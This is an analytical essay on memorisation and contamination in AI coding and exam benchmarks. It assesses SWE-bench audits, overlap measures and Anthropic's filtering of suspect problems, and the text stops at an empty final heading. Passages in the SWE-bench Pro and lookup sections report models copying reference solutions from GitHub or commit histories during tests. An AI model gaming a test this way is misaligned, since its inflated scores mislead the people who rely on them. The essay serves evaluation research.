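A model can pass a faulty test without remembering the answer. It might guess an obvious function name, or be thorough enough to fix the other two SymPy bugs without being asked. A pass is stronger evidence of memory when the required detail is harder to guess. Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Verified implies that it passed many faulty problems, but we can't tell from the score how many of those passes came from memory. Faulty tests also provide no evidence about memory on the sound tasks, where a remembered solution and an original one both pass.

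### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. With its probe, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

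An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults.

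Some of these faults make a task easier, such as weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found that weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers found 9.4%. By either count, a model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests would score between 75% and 77%. The model with the best published score, 80.3%, must therefore have passed at least 26 to 37 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. It may have remembered the missing details, looked them up or guessed them.

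Other audits of SWE-bench Pro give different totals, partly because they count different things. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). About half of these needed only changes to the grading setup or a note about the environment. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the description did not state.

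The repairs also provide some evidence against widespread memorisation. In one task, the model must list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expects the name "Sample", but models following the original description reported "Sample.app", and every attempt failed. Once the description said to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison passed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, and on 18 of them, every system tried with the old description had failed. Any model that remembered the details missing from the old descriptions could have passed, so these systems either did not remember them or did not use them. The 27 tasks are not a random sample, because the researchers found tasks to repair partly by looking at failed attempts.

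Correcting the tasks makes the scores fairer but removes a way to detect memorised answers. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, but a pass no longer suggests that it knew something the task description left out. The original fixes are still public and predate the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not prevent memorisation.

### Remembering and looking up

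A model can also find a published answer during the test, which is contamination but not memorisation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Researchers can test directly whether a model needed to look up an answer by cutting off its access. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that solved 351 tasks while copying the reference solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts most of these projects. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. It therefore copied many solutions it could have produced without GitHub, though it may have remembered some of those. The other 114 passes, nearly 16% of the benchmark, apparently depended on the lookup, apart from some random variation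 between runs.

Another team's results show roughly how large that variation is. Dan and colleagues report that when the makers of a different repaired version blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance should move results in both directions, so it can't explain most of the 186.

Researchers cannot block a model's memory in the same way, so to find out how much a remembered answer helped, they have to compare the model's code with the original or change the task so that the memory is less useful.

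### Comparing the model's code with the original

The simplest comparison measures how much of a passing solution matches the gold patch. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, made this check after noting that Anthropic already screened benchmarks for memorised problems. Their benchmark includes refactoring tasks, where the model reorganises code without changing what it does, and tasks where it writes new tests. They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of added lines that the two patches share by the number that appear in either:

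J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The solutions' average similarity to the gold patches was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 on refactoring, and between 0.08 and 0.11 on writing tests. If the models had reproduced the gold patches from memory, many solutions would have scored close to 1. Raghavendra and colleagues found no cluster of scores near 1 and no clear evidence of memorisation, though they say this does not rule it out.

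They describe the refactoring results as patches that share roughly a third to half of their added lines with the originals. This understates the overlap, because the Jaccard formula counts the unmatched lines of both patches. If two patches are the same length, a score of 0.51 means that about 68% of the lines in each also appear in the other, and 0.35 means about 52%. Some overlap is inevitable in refactoring, since the model often moves existing code and may have to use prescribed function names. Comparing the original patches with ones written by engineers who had never seen them would show how much overlap to expect without memorisation.

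Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, found much clearer signs of recitation in longer programs. In each of their 186 tasks, a model receives a description of a program and must build the whole thing in an empty folder without internet access. The tasks are based on public projects, but the descriptions and tests are new. The researchers divided the model's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and measured the share that also appeared in the original project:

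containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the set of sequences in the generated code, and R₁₂ is the set in the reference code. If 600 of the 1,000 sequences in a model's program also appear in the reference code, containment is 60%. The table covers seven of the 13 models. The solved column gives the average over four attempts, while the overlap figures come from one attempt per task.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
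|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

Coincidence is unlikely to explain the highest containment values, because all the models worked from the same descriptions and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks without exceeding 14.4% containment on any of them. The recent Claude models can evidently write out long stretches of some public programs from memory.

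This recitation did not clearly help the models pass. Ding and colleagues compared each model's pass rate on tasks above 50% containment with its pass rate on the rest. The rate on the tasks above 50% was 0.6 percentage points lower for Fable 5, 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8 and 9.6 points higher for Opus 5. One explanation is that a solution must pass every hidden test, so a mostly copied program can still fail because of one mistake.

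These differences can't show exactly how much memory contributed. The projects that a model remembers may be easier or harder than the others, and with only 25 high-overlap tasks, a difference of about ten points could be due to chance. As a rough estimate, recitation raised Opus 5's overall score by about 1.3 points if it added 9.6 points on those 25 tasks and nothing elsewhere, or by about 10 points if the model would have failed every high-overlap task it passed without it. Most of Opus 5's successes came from tasks with less than 50% overlap, although it could have used smaller remembered pieces there.

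Models differ in how much they recite, which matters when coding scores are used as a proxy for cyber skill. Opus 4.6 had no task above 50% containment, while Opus 4.8 had 24. If recitation helps even a little, some of the coding gain between them came from memory, and a forecast of cyber skill based on that gain would be too high. Comparisons between developers have the same problem, since none of the three GPT models that Ding and colleagues tested exceeded 23% containment.

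### Repeating and disguising the tasks

Another way to test for memorised answers is to repeat a task in separate sessions. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, assumes that a model will produce a memorised solution the same way each time, while solutions it works out will vary. Song gave Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified problems, five times each, at temperature zero. This setting makes a model choose its most likely next token, although small hardware differences still cause some variation.

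The score combines three measurements:

contamination score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity to the gold patch, d is how much the model's solutions differ from each other, and s is how much their similarity to the gold patch varies. For the username task and the login task from OpenAI's probe, all five solutions were identical. The model wrote them in under six seconds without seeing the project's code or giving any reasoning. In separate runs that applied the patches and ran the tests, the patches for these two tasks passed every time, and those for the other seven tasks never passed.

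The results suggest that a model can sometimes pass by reciting an answer, but identical solutions don't prove that it did. The username task's description, as Gemini recited it, includes the corrected pattern, so a model could copy much of the fix from the bug report. Song cites an earlier study in which about a third of successful SWE-bench patches had the solution in the report or its comments. A short, obvious fix also leaves little room for variation. However, the patches fitted files that the model wasn't shown, which does indicate some memory of Django's source code.

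Opus 4.6 also gave nearly identical answers to another Astropy task, but they did not match the gold patch and never passed. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution. On the task whose Astropy code Opus 4.5 had quoted to GPT-5, Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions, all of which failed. Song therefore reclassified the task as genuine reasoning and concluded that contamination can differ between versions of a model. A simpler explanation is that knowing the old code did not give either version the fix.

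Song reports that the score separated contaminated and uncontaminated problems perfectly, but the final groups match the score's own threshold of 0.6, so the separation was guaranteed. The score did not perfectly separate the groups Song had assigned before the experiment, because the Astropy task, which was later reclassified, scored 0.51, lower than two problems that Song had not suspected of contamination. Nine problems and one model are also too few to set a reliable threshold.

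Chen and colleagues disguised the projects to test more directly whether models were using memory. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests' requirements stayed the same. A model that relied on familiar names to navigate the code should do worse on the disguised version.

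| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's score fell more than those of the other three models, but its result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so the falls are not directly comparable. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most 2.0 points. In one Django task, a model took 37 actions on the original project and 217 on the disguised one, but produced the same patch.

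Misleading names could make code harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but a fall as steep as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, which could be masked by chance. The number of actions the model took is stronger evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified and only 8% on the new tasks.

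The experiment shows that familiarity with a project helps models pass, but not that they recite solutions. Knowing where to find code in Django also helps with ordinary programming, and would help an attacker search Django for flaws. That knowledge would help much less with a company's private software, so a coding score based on famous public projects may overstate how well a model would attack unfamiliar code.

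## Removing suspected items and rescoring the models

Disguising a project takes work on every task. An easier test is to remove the problems that a model may have memorised and check whether it still beats its predecessor on the rest. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, and concluded that memorisation does not explain the model's improvement. If that conclusion is wrong, part of the coding gain came from memory, and that part is a poor guide to how much the model's cyber skill improved.

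### How the filter works

Anthropic tries to keep benchmark material out of its training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. Its filter therefore examines the models' answers:

1. Collect every patch that each model wrote for a problem, over all attempts.
2. Give each patch to an auditor, itself a Claude model, along with the gold patch. The auditor returns a probability from 0 to 1 that the model memorised the solution. It looks for signs such as word-for-word copying where other solutions were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Its instructions are to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
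3. Run a simpler, rule-based check that flags a patch if its comments substantially match those in the gold patch.
4. Mark the problem as suspect if either check flags any attempt by any model.
5. Remove the suspect problems for all models, and rescore every model on the rest.
6. Repeat this for auditor thresholds across the whole range from 0 to 1.

As far as the auditor is concerned, a problem i stays in the benchmark at threshold t only if

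max p(i, m, a) ≤ t

Here p is the auditor's probability for attempt a by model m, and the maximum is over all models and attempts. A lower threshold removes more problems, and a threshold of 1 keeps them all, which gives the original scores. The published curves therefore don't seem to use the comment check, which would remove some problems even at a threshold of 1.

A single suspicious patch from any model, including Opus 4.6, removes the problem for every model. Anthropic calls this conservative against Mythos Preview, because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorised. But the filter is more likely to widen Mythos Preview's lead than to narrow it. Suppose the old model solves 400 of 500 problems and the new one solves 465, and the filter removes 20 that both solved. The lead then grows from 13.0 to 13.5 points, because the same 65 extra solutions are divided by a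 smaller total.

### What changed after filtering

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the filter therefore removed between 40 and 75 problems and left at least 9.6 points of the original 13.1-point lead. Anthropic reports that the lead stayed substantial at every threshold on all three benchmarks, except for noise once fewer than about 30 problems were left.

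The curves also show some evidence of memorisation. As the filter loosens and the flagged problems return, Mythos Preview's pass rate stays roughly the same, while Opus 4.6's and Sonnet 4.6's fall. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models could not solve.

The flagged problems may have been much harder for Opus 4.6 than the rest. If removing them narrowed Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench Verified by the full 3.5 points without changing Mythos Preview's own score, then Opus 4.6 solved about 84% of the remaining problems and only 41–61% of the flagged ones, while Mythos Preview solved about 94% of both.

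### The objection and its simulation

A filter can remove only the memorised solutions that its detector recognises. In *anthropic-error*, a short program on GitHub, kmdupr33 simulated a model whose improvement comes entirely from memory but remains after filtering.

In the simulation, the old model solves about 400 of 500 problems, or about 80%. The new model solves the same problems and about half of those the old model failed, so it scores about 90%. The program assigns each problem a random memorisation probability between 0.05 and 0.9. For the new model's roughly 50 extra solutions, it raises that probability by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9.

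The program then filters each model's problem set using that model's own probabilities. When it removes a memorised problem from the new model's set, the problem usually stays in the old model's set and counts as a failure. Anthropic's filter would remove the problem for both models. The table shows how much this difference matters, using average results calculated from the program's settings.

| Threshold | Lead with separate filters | Lead with the same problems removed for both |
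|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

With separate filters, even a perfect detector would leave the new model well ahead. The new model would keep its 400 honest solutions out of 450 remaining problems (88.9%), while the old model would have 400 out of 500 (80%). The program's most striking result therefore comes from a rule that Anthropic did not use.

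The basic objection still holds after the correction. At a threshold of 0.7, the new model still leads by 4.5 points entirely because of memorisation. The corrected simulation also reproduces the pattern in Anthropic's curves. As the threshold rises from 0.7 to 1, the old model's score falls from about 85% to 80%, while the new model's stays near 90%.

However, the simulated lead almost disappears at low thresholds, whereas Anthropic found a substantial lead at every threshold it tested. If the gain came entirely from memorisation, Anthropic could have got this result only if the auditor gave remembered solutions nearly the same probabilities of memorisation as ordinary ones. That is unlikely if the model copied text, but possible if what it remembered isn't visible in the patch.

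### How much the detector has to catch

A simpler example shows how good the detector must be. Of 500 problems, the old model solves 400. The new model solves the same 400 and 65 more, all by recall, so the scores are 80% and 93%, close to the real ones on SWE-bench Verified. The detector catches a share s of the 65 remembered problems and wrongly flags a share f of the other 435. After filtering, the models differ only on the remembered problems that the detector missed:

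remaining lead = 65(1 − s) / [435(1 − f) + 65(1 − s)]

If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the problems that were not remembered, the remaining lead is about 3 points when it catches 80% of the remembered ones and about 7 points when it catches half. The lead is 9.6 points, the minimum under Anthropic's bound on SWE-bench Verified, when the detector catches only about a third. The result therefore rules out pure recall only if the real detector catches more than about a third of the remembered problems.

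The number of removed problems doesn't show what share of the remembered solutions the detector caught. A detector that caught a third of them would remove about 43 problems in this example, or 8.6% of the benchmark. One that caught 80% would remove about 74, or 14.8%. Both percentages are within the range Anthropic reports.

Pure recall is an extreme case, and a mixture of memory and skill is more plausible. If the new model recalled only m of its 65 extra solutions and worked out the rest, the formula becomes

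remaining lead = [(65 − m)(1 − f) + m(1 − s)] / [(500 − m)(1 − f) + m(1 − s)]

The table uses the same false-alarm rate of 5%. Its last column gives the largest number of recalled solutions that would still leave a lead of 9.6 points.

| Recalled solutions caught | Lead left if all 65 were recalled | Most that could be recalled with a 9.6-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points | About 19 |
| 80% | 3.0 points | About 24 |
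| 50% | 7.3 points | About 40 |
| About a third | 9.6 points | All 65 |

Anthropic first concludes that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the gains, and later that it "does not explain" them. If the first phrase means that memorisation produced less than half of the gain, the detector must catch at least 60% of recalled solutions in this example for that conclusion to hold. A lower catch rate would be enough if the lead on SWE-bench Verified narrowed by less than 3.5 points, because memorisation could then account for less of the gain.

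The same reasoning works for the other benchmarks without assuming a false-alarm rate, because Anthropic gives a range for the share of problems it removed. If recall produced the whole lead, the detector's catch rate was

s = 1 − (1 − share removed) × (lead after / lead before)

| Benchmark | Lead before | Smallest lead after | Highest catch rate compatible with pure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 points | 9.6 points | 33–38% |
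| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 42–46% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 24.4 points | 20.9 points | 21–27% |

The evidence against pure recall is strongest for SWE-bench Pro, where recall alone could explain the lead only if the detector had missed about three-quarters of the remembered solutions. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Multilingual, where the original lead was smallest.

Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect but doesn't report how often they catch memorised problems. Checking several attempts should help. If the auditor had an 8% chance of recognising recall in each attempt and the attempts were independent, five attempts would catch about a third of the memorised problems. False alarms add up in the same way. With three models and five attempts each, a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt would flag about 14% of the problems, so the share removed is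 not an estimate of how many problems the models had memorised.

In practice, attempts at the same problem are not independent. A model that has memorised the idea behind a fix may write code that differs from the original on every attempt, and the auditor would then miss it every time. Researchers could measure the auditor's catch rate by training a model on the solutions to some problems and counting how many the auditor flags. They would need to train it on descriptions of some solutions as well as on code, because the auditor is most likely to miss solutions learned from descriptions.

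### Which problems the detector flags

The auditor can detect only solutions that resemble the gold patch, so it could easily miss other ways that memory helps. GPT-5.2, for example, could use the memorised parameter `edit_only` in its own code. A model may also have memorised which file to change, or a different fix for the same bug.

Very short fixes are also hard to judge, because a model can match the gold patch without having memorised it. Most programmers who understood the bug in Django's username check, for example, would write the same fix. If the auditor discounts this overlap, as instructed, remembered fixes pass the filter too, but counting it would remove fixes that models worked out themselves.

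Longer patches involve more choices of names, structure and comments, so a match is better evidence of memorisation. Longer patches also tend to belong to harder problems, so the filter is likely to disproportionately remove hard problems, leaving an easier benchmark. That would raise Opus 4.6's score more than Mythos Preview's, because Mythos Preview was already near the maximum on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview's lead could then narrow even if neither model had memorised anything.

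This effect could also explain the pattern in Anthropic's curves, but random false alarms could not. If the auditor wrongly flagged correct patches at random, it would mostly flag problems that both models had solved, and it would never flag those that neither had solved. Opus 4.6 would then do better on the flagged problems than on the rest, but it did worse. Either Mythos Preview had memorised some hard problems or the auditor wrongly flagged correct solutions more often when the problems were hard. Comparing flagged and unflagged problems with patches of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.

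A model can also remember a solution it did not need. In one case, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview work out, build and test its own solution before it seemed to recall the gold patch. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. The filter counts such a problem as memorised, although the model's first solution might also have passed.

A model can also match a reference fix without having memorised it. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, reports that the company Datacurve found models reading the reference fixes in SWE-bench Pro's version-control history, using ordinary commands such as `git log --all`. This happened in about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The report is second-hand, but it describes the same kind of leak that led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

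It isn't clear whether Anthropic's own runs had access to the same history. If they did, and Opus 4.6 used it as often, about 98 of the 731 problems would be affected, nearly as many as the filter could have removed at a threshold of 0.7. Most of the flags might then reflect copying during the test. Removing those problems would still be right, but the number removed would be even weaker evidence of memorisation. If the older model copied more often than the newer one, the original scores would also understate the newer model's improvement.

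### Ranking, margin and score

A stable ranking is the weakest result a filter can give. In the worked example, the new model would stay ahead of the old one even if it had recalled 64 of its 65 extra solutions. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview kept its rank is therefore compatible with a great deal of memorisation.

A stable lead is better evidence that the new model really improved, but it doesn't show that either score is free of inflation. Suppose that, of the 400 problems both models solve, they solved 40 only because they remembered them. A perfect filter would remove those 40 problems, changing the scores from 80% and 93% to 78.3% and 92.4% and increasing the lead from 13.0 to 14.1 points. If the models had not remembered those problems, they would have solved only 72% and 85% of the full benchmark.

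The filtered score is too high in this example because the filter removes remembered problems instead of counting them as failures. In the original worked example, where recall produced all 65 extra solutions, a perfect detector would leave both models with 400 correct solutions out of 435, or 92%. The new model's score would fall by only one point, although it would have scored 80% without memory. The flat curve for Mythos Preview is therefore not evidence that its score of 93.9% is uninflated.

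One model's lead over another matters most for predicting how much cyber skill has improved, and the measured correction to that lead is small. If Mythos Preview's scores stayed the same and its leads over Opus 4.6 narrowed by the full 3.5 points, its odds ratio would fall from 3.7 to 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified and from 3.1 to 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Using these lower ratios in the earlier forecast, with the Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp results unchanged, reduces the predicted Firefox score from about 33% to 31%, still far below the actual score. Removing memorised coding answers makes the forecast slightly worse, so they can't explain why the coding benchmarks underestimated the gain in exploit development.

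Anthropic applied the filter to only three of the four SWE-bench versions in its report. It left out SWE-bench Multimodal, which showed the largest gain of the four, from 27.1% for Opus 4.6 to 59% for Mythos Preview. It also did not apply the filter to Terminal-Bench.

The filtered comparison included only Claude models, so it can't show whether memorisation affects comparisons with other developers' models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro. Its lead over Opus 4.6 remained stable after filtering, but that doesn't show how much of the three-month lead would remain if every developer's models were rescored with the same filter.

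### Filtering in later reports

Anthropic gave much less detail when it released Opus 4.7. It said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some problems in the same three benchmarks and that the margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. It did not give a threshold, the number of flagged problems or any filtered scores.

ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a post on a personal blog, objected that Anthropic still advertised the unfiltered score of 64.3% without identifying the flagged problems. The post argues that this score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 58.6% and that Opus 4.7's lead is not real.

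The complaint about comparability is fair because Anthropic's footnote covers only Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show that Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 is false. For memorisation to explain the full 5.7 points, Opus 4.7 would need to have passed about 42 more problems from recall than GPT-5.5 did. This is possible, because the filter removed at least 58 SWE-bench Pro problems in the Mythos Preview comparison. Testing it would require filtered scores for both models.

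In June, Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave SWE-bench scores for the new models but referred readers to the Mythos Preview report for the memorisation screening. That screening examined patches from different models, so it can't show what the new ones have memorised. The June report also describes SWE-bench Pro as having "reduced" public leakage of solutions, whereas the April report claimed there was none.

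The SWE-bench section of Anthropic's July report on Opus 5 gives scores of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro. It does not mention the screening or give filtered versions of these scores.

Filtering would have been more useful for Fable 5 and Opus 5 than for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote out large parts of some public programs from memory, while Opus 4.6 did not. An auditor should be best at detecting long recited passages, so filtering could narrow the score gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 more than it narrowed the gap in April's comparison.

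### Private and newly written tasks

Testing a model on tasks it cannot have seen is a more direct check, because it doesn't depend on identifying memorised answers afterwards. Developers can keep the tasks private or use tasks written after the model's training data ends. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training corpus. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic gives no scores, so readers can't compare this gain with the one on SWE-bench.

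At least one figure is available for Opus 4.7, from a customer statement in Anthropic's announcement. It gives the model's score on CursorBench as 70%, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. The company that makes the programming tool Cursor draws the benchmark's tasks from real use and runs them in its own harness. The odds ratio between the two models is 1.7, the same as on SWE-bench Verified.

This agreement suggests that memorised SWE-bench solutions did not produce most of Opus 4.7's gain. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Anthropic chose which customer statements to publish. Outsiders also can't inspect the private tasks for faults or leaks. Because the result is for Opus 4.7, it can't replace a comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on private tasks.

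SWE Atlas offers a public check on the same pair of models. Its 284 tasks are newly written, and Raghavendra and colleagues chose projects whose copyleft licences require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source. They think these licences make the code unlikely to appear in the training data of proprietary models, but say they cannot rule it out. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 passed 41.9% of attempts and Opus 4.6 passed 34.9%, an odds ratio of 1.3. In a simpler shared harness, they passed 38.9% and 31.8%, an odds ratio of 1.4.

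The gain is smaller than on SWE-bench Verified or CursorBench, and memorisation may be one reason. But the tasks also differ. SWE Atlas asks models to answer questions about a codebase, write tests and reorganise code, while SWE-bench mostly asks them to fix bugs and add features. Each score also has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain some of the difference. The comparison shows that Opus 4.7 improved on new tasks, but it can't show how much memorisation raised the SWE-bench score.

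Anthropic's July report includes newer models' scores on both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, which makes the two benchmarks easy to compare. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Fable 5 | 80% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

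Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by almost the same margin on the new tasks (9.8 points on DeepSWE) as on the old ones (10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro). Memory of the public fixes therefore seems to have contributed little to the improvement, even though both models can recite long passages of public code.

The comparison between developers depends on the benchmark. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.4 points on SWE-bench Pro but trails it by 3.0 on DeepSWE. The 3-point difference is only three or four tasks, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better programmer, but the loss of a 15-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

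Memorisation could explain it, since Fable 5 recited far more public code than GPT-5.6 Sol in Ding and colleagues' tests. SWE-bench Pro's faulty tasks could also explain it, because models may differ in how they handle unclear requirements. Anthropic also took other developers' scores mostly from those developers' reports or public leaderboards, so the harness may differ between models. Whatever the cause, a gain can hold within one family of models even if comparisons between families are misleading. New coding tasks are therefore a better basis for ranking several developers' models by likely cyber skill than existing tasks filtered with a method tested on one developer's models.

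A lower score on new tasks is evidence of memorisation only if they are about as difficult as the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on the tasks that Chen and colleagues collected after its release than on SWE-bench Verified. Memorisation may explain part of that difference, but the newer tasks may also be harder. Comparing two models' score gap on old tasks with their gap on new ones, as with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, reduces this problem because the change in difficulty is the same for both.

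A new benchmark is also protected from memorisation only temporarily. Machine Herald had described DeepSWE by late May 2026, and Anthropic gives May 2026 as Opus 5's knowledge cutoff. Opus 5's training data can therefore include little public discussion of the tasks, but later models may train on published solutions. The tasks also use existing projects, so training on their code can still help a model.

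## Memorisation in exam-style and web-browsing tests

Anthropic's SWE-bench filter checks patches for signs of copying. An exam answer is often a number or a name, so a remembered answer looks the same as one the model worked out. To detect memorisation, researchers instead change the test conditions, for example by limiting the model's reasoning, removing its tools, or shortening or rewriting the questions.

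### Humanity's Last Exam at low effort

Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search and code execution. Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% and 53.1%, respectively. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it noted that the model still performed well on this exam when set to reason less before answering, which could indicate some memorisation.

Recalling an answer takes little reasoning, while working one out can take a lot. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly at high reasoning effort, and low effort halves the number they can work out. A model that works out all 60 drops to 30, while one that remembers 40 answers and works out 20 drops only to 50.

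A model that had never seen the questions could produce the second pattern if it knew the relevant facts. The University of Sydney (2026) gives an example question about closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. Answering it depends on recent scholarship about pronunciation, and a model that has read that scholarship may need little reasoning. The exam's creators rejected any question that leading models of the time could answer, so a later model's quick answer may reflect wider knowledge or exposure to the published exam.

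Efficient reasoning would also reduce the loss at low effort. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview used 226,000 tokens per task, about a fifth as many as Opus 4.6, and scored slightly higher. But memorisation could also explain some of the lower token use, because a model that recalls a likely answer only has to confirm it.

Anthropic's technical report gives Humanity's Last Exam scores only at maximum effort, so readers can't see how small the loss was at low effort. A better test would compare that loss with the loss on new questions of the same kind. If low effort lowered scores by 5 points on the old questions and 20 on the new ones, memorisation would be a much more likely explanation for the small loss on the exam.

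In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar sign inside four small open models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they estimated which digit the model favoured at each layer as it began its answer to a mathematics problem. The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when the problem was contaminated. This supports the idea that remembered answers form sooner, but the finding is about layers within a single step, not the length of the written reasoning.

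The contaminated problems also came from older tests than the clean ones, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the tests apart. A second experiment avoids this by training a model on chosen problems. After training, the detector flagged at most 45.1% of them, up from 2.2%, while the model could complete 78.5% of the problem texts exactly, up from 17.8%. The detector therefore missed more than half of the problems the model had been trained on.

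### Incomplete questions

In a partial-prompt test, the model sees only the beginning of a question and must continue it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several sets of mathematics problems. One problem from the MATH-500 benchmark begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

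The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%. AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Llama's results show that these endings are hard to guess, so Qwen's success on the older tests and failure on the newer ones is strong evidence that its training data contained many of the older problems.

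Qwen's exact completions of shortened MATH-500 problems are weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers than that it had memorised the questions. The model correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened problems, about the same share as it completed exactly, but it could have recalled the question and then worked out the answer.

A training experiment suggests that this exposure distorted research results. Other researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score improved even when they rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. On these, correct rewards reliably improved performance but random rewards did not. They concluded that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised material. The new problems were pure arithmetic, so the type of task may explain some of the difference.

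A model can also pass a partial-prompt test despite heavy contamination, because the test detects only exact wording. When He and colleagues reworded contaminated problems, exact completion flagged just 16.7% of them for Qwen2.5-7B. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, raised Llama 2's score from around 50% to nearly 89%. A model trained this way might not be able to recite the original questions.

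### Rewritten questions and new exams

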